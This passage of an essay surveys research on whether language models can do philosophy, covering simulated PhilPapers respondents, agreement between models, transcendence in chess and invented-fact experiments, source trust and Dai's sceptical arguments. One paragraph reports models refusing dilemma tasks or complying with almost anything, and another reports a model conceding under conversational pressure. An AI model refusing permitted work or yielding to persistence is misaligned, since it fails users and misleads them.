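Many of the simulated philosophers converged on the stereotype of their specialism rather than on a single set of views. In the full PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to endorse an Aristotelian account of practical reason (how people should reason about what to do). In the simulations the difference averaged 69 points and was significant for all seven models. In Shi and Haupt's own sample it was 1.9 points, but that sample had fewer than five such specialists, so the full survey is the better comparison. It shows that the link is real but that the models made it more than two and a half times too strong.

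Other links seem to come from little more than a shared word. In GPT-5.1's answers, being a philosopher of biology had a correlation of 0.93 with holding the biological view of personal identity, on which a person is a living organism. A correlation of 1 would mean that the specialism perfectly predicted the view. The full survey found no significant link between the two. Its strongest correlation between any specialism and any position was 0.29. The strongest in the sample of 277 was 0.57, which small numbers probably inflate.

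The models did well where the stereotype is accurate. For example, 77.8% of philosophers of religion endorse theism, a far higher share than in the rest of the profession, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this pattern.

These figures suggest that some of the variety in the models' answers came from exaggerating the differences between specialisms. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for about 8% of the variance in a position (0.29 squared). Predicting each philosopher's expected score from that one link would therefore produce about 8% of the human variance, whereas the models produced 42% to 70%. The comparison is rough, because a full profile has more information than a single link and the most likely answer varies more than the expected score. But links this weak seem unlikely to justify that much variety.

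Shi and Haupt also tested whether the models' answers to different questions were related in the same way as humans' answers. Human physicalists, for instance, tend to be atheists, with a correlation of about 0.52. The models' correlations between pairs of questions bore little resemblance to the human ones. Claude's were the closest, but they correlated with the human ones at only 0.16. The human data has many gaps, which make the human correlations noisy and would weaken the match even for a perfect model.

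### What fine-tuning changed

Shi and Haupt used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on Llama to test whether training on real answers would help. DPO shows a model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. They built 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers' answers to the 2009 PhilPapers survey. The preferred answer was the philosopher's own, and the other was its reverse, so "accept" was paired with "reject".

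The strength of the correlations between questions became much more realistic, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution of correlations falling by 60%, from 0.155 to 0.062. But the match on particular pairs of questions barely improved, from 0.064 to 0.083 on the measure where Claude scored 0.16. Llama had learned roughly how strongly philosophers' views correlate, but much less about which views go together.

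The average variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher now gave the same answer. But answers about functionalism, a theory of consciousness, became much more varied. Llama also hedged more often, and the number of replies favouring a "combination of views", which was not a permitted option, rose from 686 to 2,312.

Shi and Haupt offer several possible causes, among them too little data and a training method that favours a single correct answer. The mathematics of DPO gives some support to the suspicion about the method. Suppose that a share p of philosophers prefer answer A to its reverse, B, and that nothing in the prompt tells the two camps apart. The training loss is then lowest when

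odds of A over B = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that Shi and Haupt put at 0.1. If the odds start even, a majority of 60% to 40% becomes 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A a probability of 98%. That is the same sharpening as sampling at a temperature of 0.1. Two passes over a few thousand examples won't take a model all the way to this optimum. A prompt that separated the camps would also weaken the effect, but the 2009 answers came without explicit information about the people who gave them.

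### Simulated publics

Researchers who use language models to simulate the general public have found similar losses of variation, some of them larger. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated Singaporeans with real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about morality, religion and politics. On average, the simulated samples had 23% to 24% of the real standard deviation. The simulated philosophers had very roughly 65% to 83% by the same measure, perhaps because a list of specialisms gives a model more information for telling people apart.

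The simulated Singaporeans all gave the same answer on each of seven ethical questions, but on homosexuality the spread of their answers was 66% to 70% of the human spread. The researchers' explanation is that the models recognised homosexuality as Singapore's one live moral dispute. So a model may keep the disagreements that its training text presents as disagreements and lose the ones that people rarely write about. It would then be more likely to preserve disagreement about free will, which textbooks describe as contested, than about specialist questions debated in only a few journal articles.

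Simulation also reduces the variety of answers more for some populations than for others. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), simulated respondents from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations kept 70% to 87% of the spread in real people's answers, while those from Nigeria kept 11%. Fine-tuning on survey answers made the models more accurate but their answers less varied. The most accurate model picked the right answer 57.9% of the time and kept half of the human spread. Training on real answers had much the same effect in the philosophers' case, improving one kind of fidelity while reducing variety. *Tastes without distinction* (2026), a paper on musical taste, concludes from earlier studies that simulated samples faithfully reproduce only the coarsest averages.

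Some of this narrowing comes from predicting opinions with limited information, whatever the method. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) compared language models with ordinary statistical predictors trained on survey data, and all the methods lost variance. The best guess about a stranger's opinion from a few facts is a typical one, so a thousand such guesses will vary less than the opinions of a thousand people. The language models' answers had a more realistic spread than those of the statistical predictors, but were less accurate about individuals.

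Uniform answers also don't mean that a model has lost the other views. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model could describe how opinion was divided, but gave a single answer in over 94% of calls when it was supposed to sample from that division. With personas, 57% of persona-question combinations produced the same answer in all fifty attempts. Such a model could correctly tell a user that philosophers are split over Newcomb's problem, yet choose both boxes every time it was asked to sample an answer.

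### Agreement between models

All these studies gave the model somebody to imitate. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, instead gave the 2020 PhilPapers survey to a range of models to see how they would answer on their own. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, most of the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn had not expected this of systems marketed as ideologically different, such as Claude and Grok. He says the models "compress the disagreement space". The university's account gives no percentages, so the size of the effect is unclear.

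Freeborn found that the models' shared position clearly differed from the average philosopher's on some questions. For example, the models preferred vegetarianism or veganism to eating meat. He also noticed that their answers resembled the beliefs of two overlapping movements: effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and Bayesian rationalism, which treats beliefs as probabilities to be updated.

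A smaller exercise points the same way. *The AIs seem like EAs* reports where models said they would give some money if they had it. Eight of the nine model versions and settings, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, put global health first. If the models had merely absorbed what most people write about charity, they might have chosen more local causes.

The wording of the question also matters. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal test of five older models, asked, "How would you answer these philosophical questions if you had opinions on them?" The sample answers are definite. One set includes accepting the B-theory of time, on which no moment is specially "now", and switching the trolley to save more lives. So models that survey the field in conversation can give verdicts on a questionnaire, which suggests that withholding a verdict is at least partly a matter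 of conversational style.

Models that agree on a questionnaire may still behave differently. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a set of 100 ethical dilemmas by Benedict Brady, such as a sales executive demanding confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude models refused tasks rather than lie, while Grok carried out almost anything users requested. Questionnaire results are also mixed. Tunguz's *Godless Hippies* reports that The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey and found them far apart, although most fell in the half of the map that favours self-expression and individualism.

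### Do uniform answers show a lack of judgment?

A model that always gives the same answer to a disputed question may still have weighed the arguments. A hundred competent logicians will all say that "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained" is invalid, and their agreement counts in their favour. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes the related point that chatbots' answers should become more alike as they become more accurate. The paper warns that readers who get most of their information from chatbots may meet fewer points of view, which is a loss even if the one view they meet is well argued.

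Variety in a model's answers is no better as evidence of philosophical judgment. A random number generator weighted by the PhilPapers survey percentages would closely reproduce the profession's disagreements without exercising any judgment.

The main studies of narrowing also did not test judgment, because neither gave the model an argument to assess. The realism questionnaire told respondents to answer "according to your immediate inclination" with a single number, and Shi and Haupt required a list of chosen options and "no other text". They measured which positions a model attributes to people, so a model that exaggerates how closely philosophers' views follow their specialisms is making an error about philosophers. A person could be just as wrong about what classicists believe and still be an excellent judge of Aristotle's arguments.

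The models in Freeborn's study were not guessing what anyone else thought, so their agreement needs a different explanation. It may come from shared training, since developers draw on much of the same public text and later make similar choices about how an assistant should sound. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) note that most commercial models lean liberal in ethics and politics, for reasons that remain unclear. If shared training explains the agreement, five models that agree are closer to one piece of evidence than to five independent ones.

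The other possible explanation is that the models agree because some arguments are better than others. Philosophers settle some questions without experiments. For example, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* says philosophers now plausibly know that logical positivism, the doctrine that statements nobody could verify are meaningless, is false. If people can find that out by reasoning, agreement between models might sometimes reflect good reasoning too, or at least the good reasoning in their training text.

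There is a hint of this on factual questions. PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok agreed with its rivals on contested scientific claims, and that all of them gave evidence for their positions. The models were less confident, and agreed less, about how readily life begins on Earth-like planets, which scientists don't know. They seem to be responding to the strength of the evidence, although they could get the same result by copying scientists' confidence.

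The two explanations are easier to tell apart in philosophy. If the models were only copying philosophers' confidence, they should agree least on the questions that divide philosophers most, but Freeborn often found that they agreed on those questions. Anyone who attributes this agreement to better arguments has to explain why the same arguments haven't persuaded the philosophers who wrote them. The combination of views is also suspicious, because favoring Bayesian probability doesn't logically commit anyone to vegetarianism, yet the two often occur together in certain online communities that write a great deal. A defender could answer that both come from taking numbers and suffering seriously. On present evidence, shared training seems to me the likelier source of most of the agreement, though the models might still notice a bad argument for one of these views.

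One way to probe this is to have models argue with one another. A reader commenting on *LLMs' views on philosophy 2026* describes pasting replies back and forth between GPT-5, which defended moral realism (the view that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion), and Claude Opus 4.1, which opposed it. Opus eventually conceded. GPT-5 may have had the better argument, or Opus may have yielded to its persistence, as Freeborn warns that models can shift under conversational pressure. Repeating the exchange with GPT-5 defending the opposite side would help show which explanation is right.

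## The view that imitation yields more skill than any one author has

Pooling opinions can produce more accurate answers than any one person gives. Suppose three experts answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right on 21.6% of the questions and exactly two are right on another 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If the experts all make the same mistakes, perhaps because they had the same teacher, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as each expert alone.

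Larger groups gain more, but only where their members err separately:

| How the experts answer | One expert | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 64.8% | 98% |
| From a common source on half the questions, independently on the rest | 60% | 62.4% | 79% |
| Always from a common source | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Independently, but wrong more often than right | 40% | 35.2% | 2% |

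In the second row, the majority is never more than 80% accurate, however many experts vote, because they all repeat the mistakes of their common source. In the last row, voting lowers accuracy.

A language model can work like this vote without anyone designing it to. If its training text contains equal amounts from each expert, sampling from it is like asking one expert at random, which gives the right answer 60% of the time. At temperature zero, the model gives the majority's answer. The same sharpening turned a narrow lead for virtue ethics into unanimity, but here it removes errors.

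### Transcendence

Researchers who study imitation usually expect less from it. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard view, that an algorithm copying a flawed expert will copy the flaws as well unless its designers allow for them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model trained only to imitate could do better than that. Let R(f) be the average score that f earns on a set of test questions. If the experts are f₁ to fₖ and the trained model is f̂, transcendence is the case in which

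R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

so the model has to beat the best of the experts, not just their average.

Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfect training, with every expert equally likely to answer any given question. The best imitator is then a perfect copy of the mixture, so its score is the average of the experts' scores:

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ)

Under these assumptions, a model's expected score with ordinary sampling is an average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score and transcendence never occurs. Lowering the temperature produces transcendence if the model's most probable answers score higher on average than the best expert's answers.

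They prove that this happens in two cases. In the first, a single expert knows every answer but picks at random 40% of the time. With four options, the expert is right on 70% of questions, 60% through knowledge and 10% through luck. The right answer is always the most probable one, so a model at temperature zero scores 100%. In the second, several specialists guess outside their own fields. If three specialists each know a different third of the subject and guess among four options elsewhere, each scores 50%. On any question, the right answer receives half of the pooled probability and each wrong answer about 17%, so the model again scores 100%. Both proofs assume that wrong answers are random, so only the right answer gets more support than chance would give it.

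### The chess experiment

Real players' mistakes are not random, so Zhang and colleagues trained networks on human chess games. The games were played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess site whose database for January to October of that year holds about a billion games. Each network had 50 million parameters and was trained to predict the text of the game records. One network's data included only players rated up to 1,000, another's up to 1,300 and a third's up to 1,500. The records contained moves and results but no ratings, and nobody gave the networks the rules. During play, the networks received only the list of moves so far, without a view of the board, and forfeited a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

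To rate the networks, Zhang and colleagues had them play 300 games each against three levels of Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached about 1,450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about 1,500. Neither was trained on any games by players that strong. By the usual rating formula, the first network's 450-point lead over the strongest players in its training data means it would score about 93% against them. The advantage depended on low temperature, as the theory predicts.

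Most of the improvement came from a few positions. At low temperature, the 1,000 network's estimated chance of winning rose on average from 37.80% to 39.95%, but in some positions it rose by more than five percentage points. The network picked Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. A weak player can play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the pooled probabilities still favour a sound move at the critical moment.

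The third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was too uniform. They measured how widely players' choices varied in common positions and found that the variety fell as the rating cap rose. They liken a 1,000-rated player to "a noisy 1500 rated player", but say that a 1,500-rated player isn't a noisy 2,000-rated one. Presumably stronger players make fewer careless slips, and more of their remaining mistakes come from overlooking what their peers also overlook. Another possible explanation is that 1,500 may be about as well as a network of this size can play without the board position as input, since the other two networks both ended up near that rating.

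Zhang and colleagues say that low temperature removed errors, but that they have no evidence of it producing solutions beyond what a human expert could devise. The equivalent in philosophy would be an essay without the slips that individual philosophers make, rather than an argument none of them could have thought of.

### Denoising, selection and generalisation

A group can outdo its members by voting, by sending each question to whichever member knows the subject, or by combining what several members know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call these routes skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation, and tested each on an invented world. They kept the structure of a real database of facts but replaced the names with fictional ones, so that no model could already know its facts. The resulting world had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts.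 They then trained a language model on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each with a different mixture of true and false beliefs.

In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same proportion of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. The model can succeed when most experts are wrong because their wrong answers differ. For example, about twenty experts name a person's true birthplace, while the other eighty name many different places. On a yes-or-no question, eighty wrong experts would all give the same wrong answer, and the model would repeat it.

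Selection doesn't require independent errors, which matters because people outside a field often share the same misconceptions about it. It requires people to write more about what they know. For two experts, *a* and *b*, let r(x) be an expert's expected score on question x and g(x) the share of the text on that question which the expert wrote. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model which reproduces the mixture can beat both experts only if

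average of [(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

where the average is over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to have written more about it. The proof is short. To beat *a*, the model needs the average of g_b × (r_b − rₐ) to be positive, which means that it gains more from *b*'s better answers than it loses from *b*'s worse ones. To beat *b*, it needs the same with the letters exchanged. Adding the two conditions gives the theorem.

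Suppose a logician answers 90% of logic questions and 50% of ethics questions correctly, an ethicist does the reverse, and a test covers both fields equally. Each scores 70%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a model that copies the mixture is right 82% of the time in both fields, even without a lower temperature. If each wrote half the text in each field, the model scores 70%, and if each wrote 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 58%.

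The model is no more accurate here than its text, which is also right 82% of the time because both authors wrote mainly about what they knew. The theorem's condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the logician were right 90% of the time in both fields, the ethicist were right 50% of the time, and the logician wrote 80% of the text, the condition would hold, but the model would be right 82% of the time, less often than the logician.

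Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their invented world into 5,000 areas and varying how closely experts kept to the areas they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert's chance of mentioning a fact equalled the expert's accuracy in that area, so experts who knew nothing about an area wrote nothing about it. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the world, a model trained on the writing of enough experts was almost perfectly accurate. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

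Generalisation is the most ambitious route because it requires the model to give a right answer that no expert could have given. One author may know who wrote a film's screenplay, and another may know which award that person won, but neither knows which award the film's screenwriter won. A model could in principle store both facts in a common form and join them. Abreu and colleagues argue that it will do so if learning a general rule for joining facts is simpler than memorising every joined pair. In their simplified account, the rule is simpler when the number of joined examples in the training text is at least the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for the rule's complexity.

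The results were weaker than for the other routes. The training text included 80,000 joined facts that a single expert knew, and the test used joined facts whose parts were known by different experts. A one-billion-parameter Llama model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut that needed no joining. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised the score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate step (the screenwriter's name, in the film example) before answering, it got over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that written reasoning turns generalisation back into selection, because some expert knew each step.

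With 80,000 joined examples and about 54,500 single facts, their inequality would seem to hold unless its constant term is large, yet the model still failed on most questions it had to answer in one go. So the account fits an ideal learner better than it fits the model in the experiment. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. In all their experiments, somebody already knew every piece, and there was an answer key. This leaves open whether philosophers' errors are independent enough, or their writing concentrated enough on what they get right, for any of this to help in philosophy.

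### Learning which sources to trust

A model that perfectly copied a mixture of authors would give the most weight to whoever wrote most, but a model might also learn which authors are more reliable and give their claims more weight. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with made-up names for famous people. Their training text included definitions, such as one saying that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the questions and answers and the other only for definitions that contradicted them.

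The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new names, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about those names better when the definition had carried the reliable string. Nothing in this later training rewarded the difference, so the earlier training must have changed how the model learned from each source. The effect was small, grew with model size and first became noticeable at a billion parameters. *Taken out of context* (2023) found a similar effect with two invented news sources that gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots. After training, models repeated the more reliable source's description, even if that source had been right only 75% of the time.

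A model can also absorb false claims because their source is usually reliable. In one experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached the reliable source's string to true definitions 95% of the time instead of always, and the unreliable source's string to false definitions equally often. The model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source. On one test it also did better with definitions that carried a new string than with those from the reliable source, which the researchers could not explain. They used only toy data, and a model that learns from real text has to infer reliability from much subtler signs.

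In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that truthful writers share features such as formality, so a model can group them into a "truthful persona" and draw on it for subjects it has not met before. They trained Alpaca, an early chatbot, on truthful answers to questions that attract popular misconceptions, then tested it on other questions about unrelated subjects. The share of its answers judged truthful rose from 39% to 74% under automatic scoring, and from 32% to 58% under human scoring. Training on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. On a different collection of misconceptions, however, truthful training raised the human score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

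A small arithmetic experiment showed how much a network's answers for a new writer depend on which known writers the newcomer resembles. Joshi and colleagues invented writers who used several mathematical symbols, each with a correct and an incorrect meaning, and trained a network on the writers' equations. If some writers were reliable about every symbol, the network treated a new writer who had been reliable so far as reliable about a symbol the newcomer had never used. If each writer was reliable about only some of the symbols, the network gave mostly false answers for the most truthful newcomer, because the known writer whom the newcomer most resembled was wrong about that symbol.

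Which statements appear together in a text can also help a model tell true ones from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network on text where true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. In philosophy, this mechanism would reward a model for learning which claims tend to appear together, but the claims of a well-developed false theory also support one another and appear together.

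Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested that problem. He trained networks on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability a network gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and all the possible wrong ones. A network that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter network scored 59.0%, so it did somewhat more than copy. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the length of the answers.

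The pattern has exceptions. Networks smaller than 86 million parameters did not favor the correct answer even over random errors, and networks somewhat favored it over one consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation. The networks were also tiny by current standards. In a related test on larger networks, with up to three billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell from 55% to 43% when the choice of error followed a learnable pattern. Consistent errors are more worrying for philosophy, since a mistaken school is more likely to be wrong systematically than at random.

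Larger models often fail to use the information they have about a source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training a model on documents labelled as false can still make it more likely to treat them as true, even though it easily identifies them as false when asked. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model fully kept an untrustworthy source out of its summaries, despite instructions to ignore it.

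*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) offers a sharper test, because it is possible to calculate the right response. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a hint from a source whose accuracy they stated. If the source is right with probability s and spreads its errors evenly, the hint should multiply the odds of the hinted answer by

3s / (1 − s)

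which is 7 for a source that is right 70% of the time, 1 for one that is right 25% of the time, and 0 for one that is never right. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. They also moved further for a source with 1% accuracy than for one with 5%. Learning that some sources deserve more trust is therefore some way from weighing testimony well.

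### Predicting an author and being one

Another argument for latent skill is that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023) makes this argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, using lists of products and their prime factors. An author who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have started with the two primes and multiplied them, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. Other texts report experimental results or took days to write, and the model has to predict each word of them in one pass.

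Yudkowsky applies the point to mistakes as well. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors could reproduce them on stage without being as error-prone as you are. By the same reasoning, a model that reproduces a philosopher's confusions might understand them better than the philosopher does.

Joshi and colleagues have some evidence that a model can work out an answer that the writer it is imitating wouldn't give. In an arithmetic experiment, they used a simple classifier to look for answers in a network's internal state just before it completed an equation. Even when the equation belonged to a mostly untruthful writer, the classifier recovered the correct answer 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. It did much worse at recovering the answer to an unrelated operation. The network seems to have worked out both answers and then given the one that suited the writer.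 However, the network was small and its training text contained both answers, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation can produce knowledge that no author had.

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* claims that prediction is "harder than being an actual human". Some commenters objected that being human has no fixed level of difficulty, and that a training objective reveals little about how well a limited system will do on it. Yudkowsky endorsed a more modest reading, that prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This reading is enough to answer the claim that human text must cap a model at human level. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise argues that describing a system's training task is not enough to establish what the system is.

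The modest reading doesn't settle how strongly training rewards philosophical insight. Suppose that understanding the weak step in an argument raises the probability of one crucial word, in a text of 10,000 tokens, from 20% to 80%. The penalty on that word falls by 1.39, but the average penalty over the text falls by only 0.00014. Slightly better guesses about commas could lower the average by as much. Skills that help with many kinds of text, such as following who said what or keeping track of a negation, lower it far more, so pretraining more plausibly builds those first. A good deal of philosophical competence may come from such general skills, even if little of the text is philosophy.

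This view faces a further difficulty, which would remain even if a model predicted text perfectly. Predicting an author requires a model of the author, and judging whether the author's claims are true helps only as far as it bears on what the author is likely to write. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood until Percy Heawood found the flaw in 1890. Mathematicians who discussed the proof before then generally accepted it, so a language model trained on everything written up to 1889 would have predicted them less accurately if it had expected them to point out the flaw. Training would reward it for predicting their confidence, whether or not it could detect the mistake.

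The same holds for a philosophical argument with a flaw that its critics have missed. The model might have learned enough from other arguments to detect the flaw, and a suitable request might bring out this latent ability. If the imaginary model of 1889 were asked to referee Kempe's proof and identified the step that Heawood later attacked, it would have shown a skill that none of the mathematicians it learned from had managed to apply to that proof.

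## The view that the model learns how philosophy reads but not how to judge it

A language model asked to referee a philosophy paper will typically restate the thesis, praise the writing, raise a few objections and ask for a sharper distinction. Human referees' reports look much the same, and sceptics accept that a model can learn this pattern from the written record. They doubt that it also learns to find the objection that would defeat the paper's argument, because published philosophy shows what good philosophers wrote but much less of how they decided what was good.

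Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued for a version of this view since 2019. *Could AI help solve philosophy* (2026), Forethought's interview with him, discusses whether AI systems' philosophical competence is bound to lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

### Badly drawn hands

In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI doing philosophy to AI drawing hands. Image generators of the time drew most things well but often gave people six fingers or two thumbs. His explanations included that a hand can take a huge number of poses, that any one picture shows only part of it, and that hands fill few of a picture's pixels, so a generator gains little in training by getting them right. He still expected developers to solve the problem with hands, because it had remedies that philosophy lacks.

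| | Drawing hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data is scarce | Yes | Yes |
| Much of the available data is unhelpful | Yes | Yes |
| The subject is a small part of the data | Yes | Yes |
| People can quickly produce more good data | Yes | No |
| People understand the principles involved | Yes | No |
| People can easily recognise success | Yes | No |

A shortage of good examples would not by itself prevent a model from learning philosophical judgment, since image generators have become much better at drawing hands. But good examples of philosophy take much longer to produce. A photographer can take a hundred pictures of hands in an hour, while a philosopher may need a year to write one good paper.

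A language model could make fewer philosophical mistakes by keeping to familiar arguments, without getting any better at judging unfamiliar ones. This would resemble a trick that worked with image generators in 2024, which was to list "hands" among the things to leave out. The generator then drew fewer hands, and those it did draw looked better, possibly because it kept to the ordinary poses it had been trained on most.

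People may also disagree about what counts as success. A commenter on Dai's post imagined a model that writes superbly in the style of Jacques Derrida. Analytic philosophers, who prize explicit argument, would call its work bad philosophy, and a phenomenologist might say the same of a model that wrote like an analytic philosopher. Dai replied that he would first try to understand what each tradition is doing. He guessed that if there isn't time for that, developers will choose the training text by their own taste in philosophy. The problem is smaller within a single tradition, because its members share more standards.

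### A method that nobody has written down

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no established method for answering. Mathematicians can settle a dispute with a proof, which others can usually check in much less time than it took to find. Philosophers can answer each argument with a counterargument, and perhaps no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle the dispute.

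Dai compares philosophy to an idealised computer that may change its answer at any time. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and its last answer is correct, but someone watching it never knows whether it has stopped for good. Such a machine is difficult to copy from its visible behaviour because it may have an internal state that no observer can see, and because an observer who doesn't understand the machine can't tell whether the copy would settle on the same answers. A copy of moral philosophy might reproduce every change of opinion up to now and then get the next one wrong.

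Science has an idealised account of how to learn from evidence, called Solomonoff induction. It starts with every computer program that could have produced the observations, gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and drops the programs that new observations contradict. It is far too demanding to run, but it makes precise the idea that simple theories deserve more credit. Philosophy has no equivalent, so nobody can compare a model's reasoning with an account of how philosophers ought to reason.

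Dai divides a philosopher's work into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and adjusting a hidden state of mind that affects all later proposals and evaluations. He thought a machine might learn to evaluate arguments without too much difficulty, but that it would have too few examples to learn how philosophers come up with ideas and no way to observe how their minds change. Current models can produce a hundred arguments on request, but these may not be the ones a good philosopher would think worth pursuing.

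### What philosophers throw away

Dai's account suggests a more exact argument about imitation, although he does not set it out in this form:

1. Philosophers show their judgment largely in what they reject, including their own drafts and the claims they weaken because of private doubts.
2. They seldom publish those drafts and doubts.
3. A model that imitates published work can learn only what that work reveals.
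4. The model therefore learns what finished philosophy looks like, but not how philosophers decide what to keep.

A little algebra shows why missing drafts could matter. Let d(x) be the share of arguments of kind *x* among all those that philosophers think of, and s(x) the proportion of them that philosophers keep. The share of kind *x* in print is then

p(x) ∝ d(x) s(x)

and pretraining fits the model to p. Suppose that 90% of the published arguments on some problem are of kind A and 10% are of kind B. Philosophers may think of both kinds equally often but keep A nine times as often, because B usually fails. Or they may think of A nine times as often and keep the same proportion of each. The published arguments have the same proportions in both cases, so a model trained on them alone would come out the same too, although only in the first case do philosophers regard B as the worse kind of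 argument.

The published record contains many rejected arguments, because philosophers constantly attack one another's work. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a paper arguing that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. For decades afterwards, philosophers proposed revised definitions of knowledge and others published counterexamples to them. A model trained on that literature has been exposed to many proposed definitions together with the counterexamples that defeated them.

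Even an older model could extract philosophers' positions from their papers. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* (2024), Max Noichl, a philosopher at Utrecht University, reports using GPT-4o to go through 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI. The model found 6,059 distinct positions and scored each author's attitude to them from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). Noichl's map of the results separated groups of papers that accept the Chinese room argument from groups that reject it. That argument denies that running a program is enough for understanding. A model that can identify who rejects an argument may still be unable to judge whether they are right to reject it.

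Philosophers also sometimes retract their own views in print. Frank Jackson invented Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, as an argument against physicalism. He later rejected its conclusion and published his reasons. But when Hume admitted, in a 1740 appendix to his *Treatise*, that he could no longer defend his account of personal identity, he explained the difficulty so briefly that scholars still argue about what it was. A model can learn from the appendix that Hume was dissatisfied, but it can learn little of the judgment behind his dissatisfaction.

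Training text also includes student essays and forum posts, which contain many arguments that a professional would have discarded. A model could learn something about what philosophers filter out by comparing these with journal articles. But journal articles also differ from student essays in length, vocabulary and number of references. Sceptics suspect that models learn these differences instead, since doing so could be enough to predict both kinds of text very well.

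A model can learn only what the text reveals, but a text can reveal things that its author never states. The small network that Andreas trained inferred which kind of author had written each article, although no article named the kind. Such inference can't distinguish between two histories that would have produced the same text, as in the example of arguments A and B. That requires other evidence, which developers could get by collecting successive drafts or recording philosophers as they think aloud.

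Such recordings would have gaps. Philosophers interviewed for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* said that putting a half-formed idea into words can be difficult and even disruptive, and that some of their thinking doesn't happen in language. Some also described choosing between approaches without noticing, so no draft would contain the alternatives they never consciously considered.

Dai adds that philosophers who have read the same literature on a problem can reach very different conclusions. Something besides the literature must therefore contribute to their conclusions, and a model trained on the literature may not acquire it. However, this is evidence about philosophers' positions rather than their ability to judge arguments. Two philosophers who disagree about free will may still agree about which of a student's arguments are invalid, and they may have learned to recognize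 invalid arguments partly by reading the same papers.

The argument from discarded drafts gives good reason to think that a model learns little about how philosophers choose among their own ideas before publishing. But the sceptics also need to show that a model can't learn to criticise, and the argument supports that much less, since philosophers do so much of their criticism in public.

### Older models as evidence

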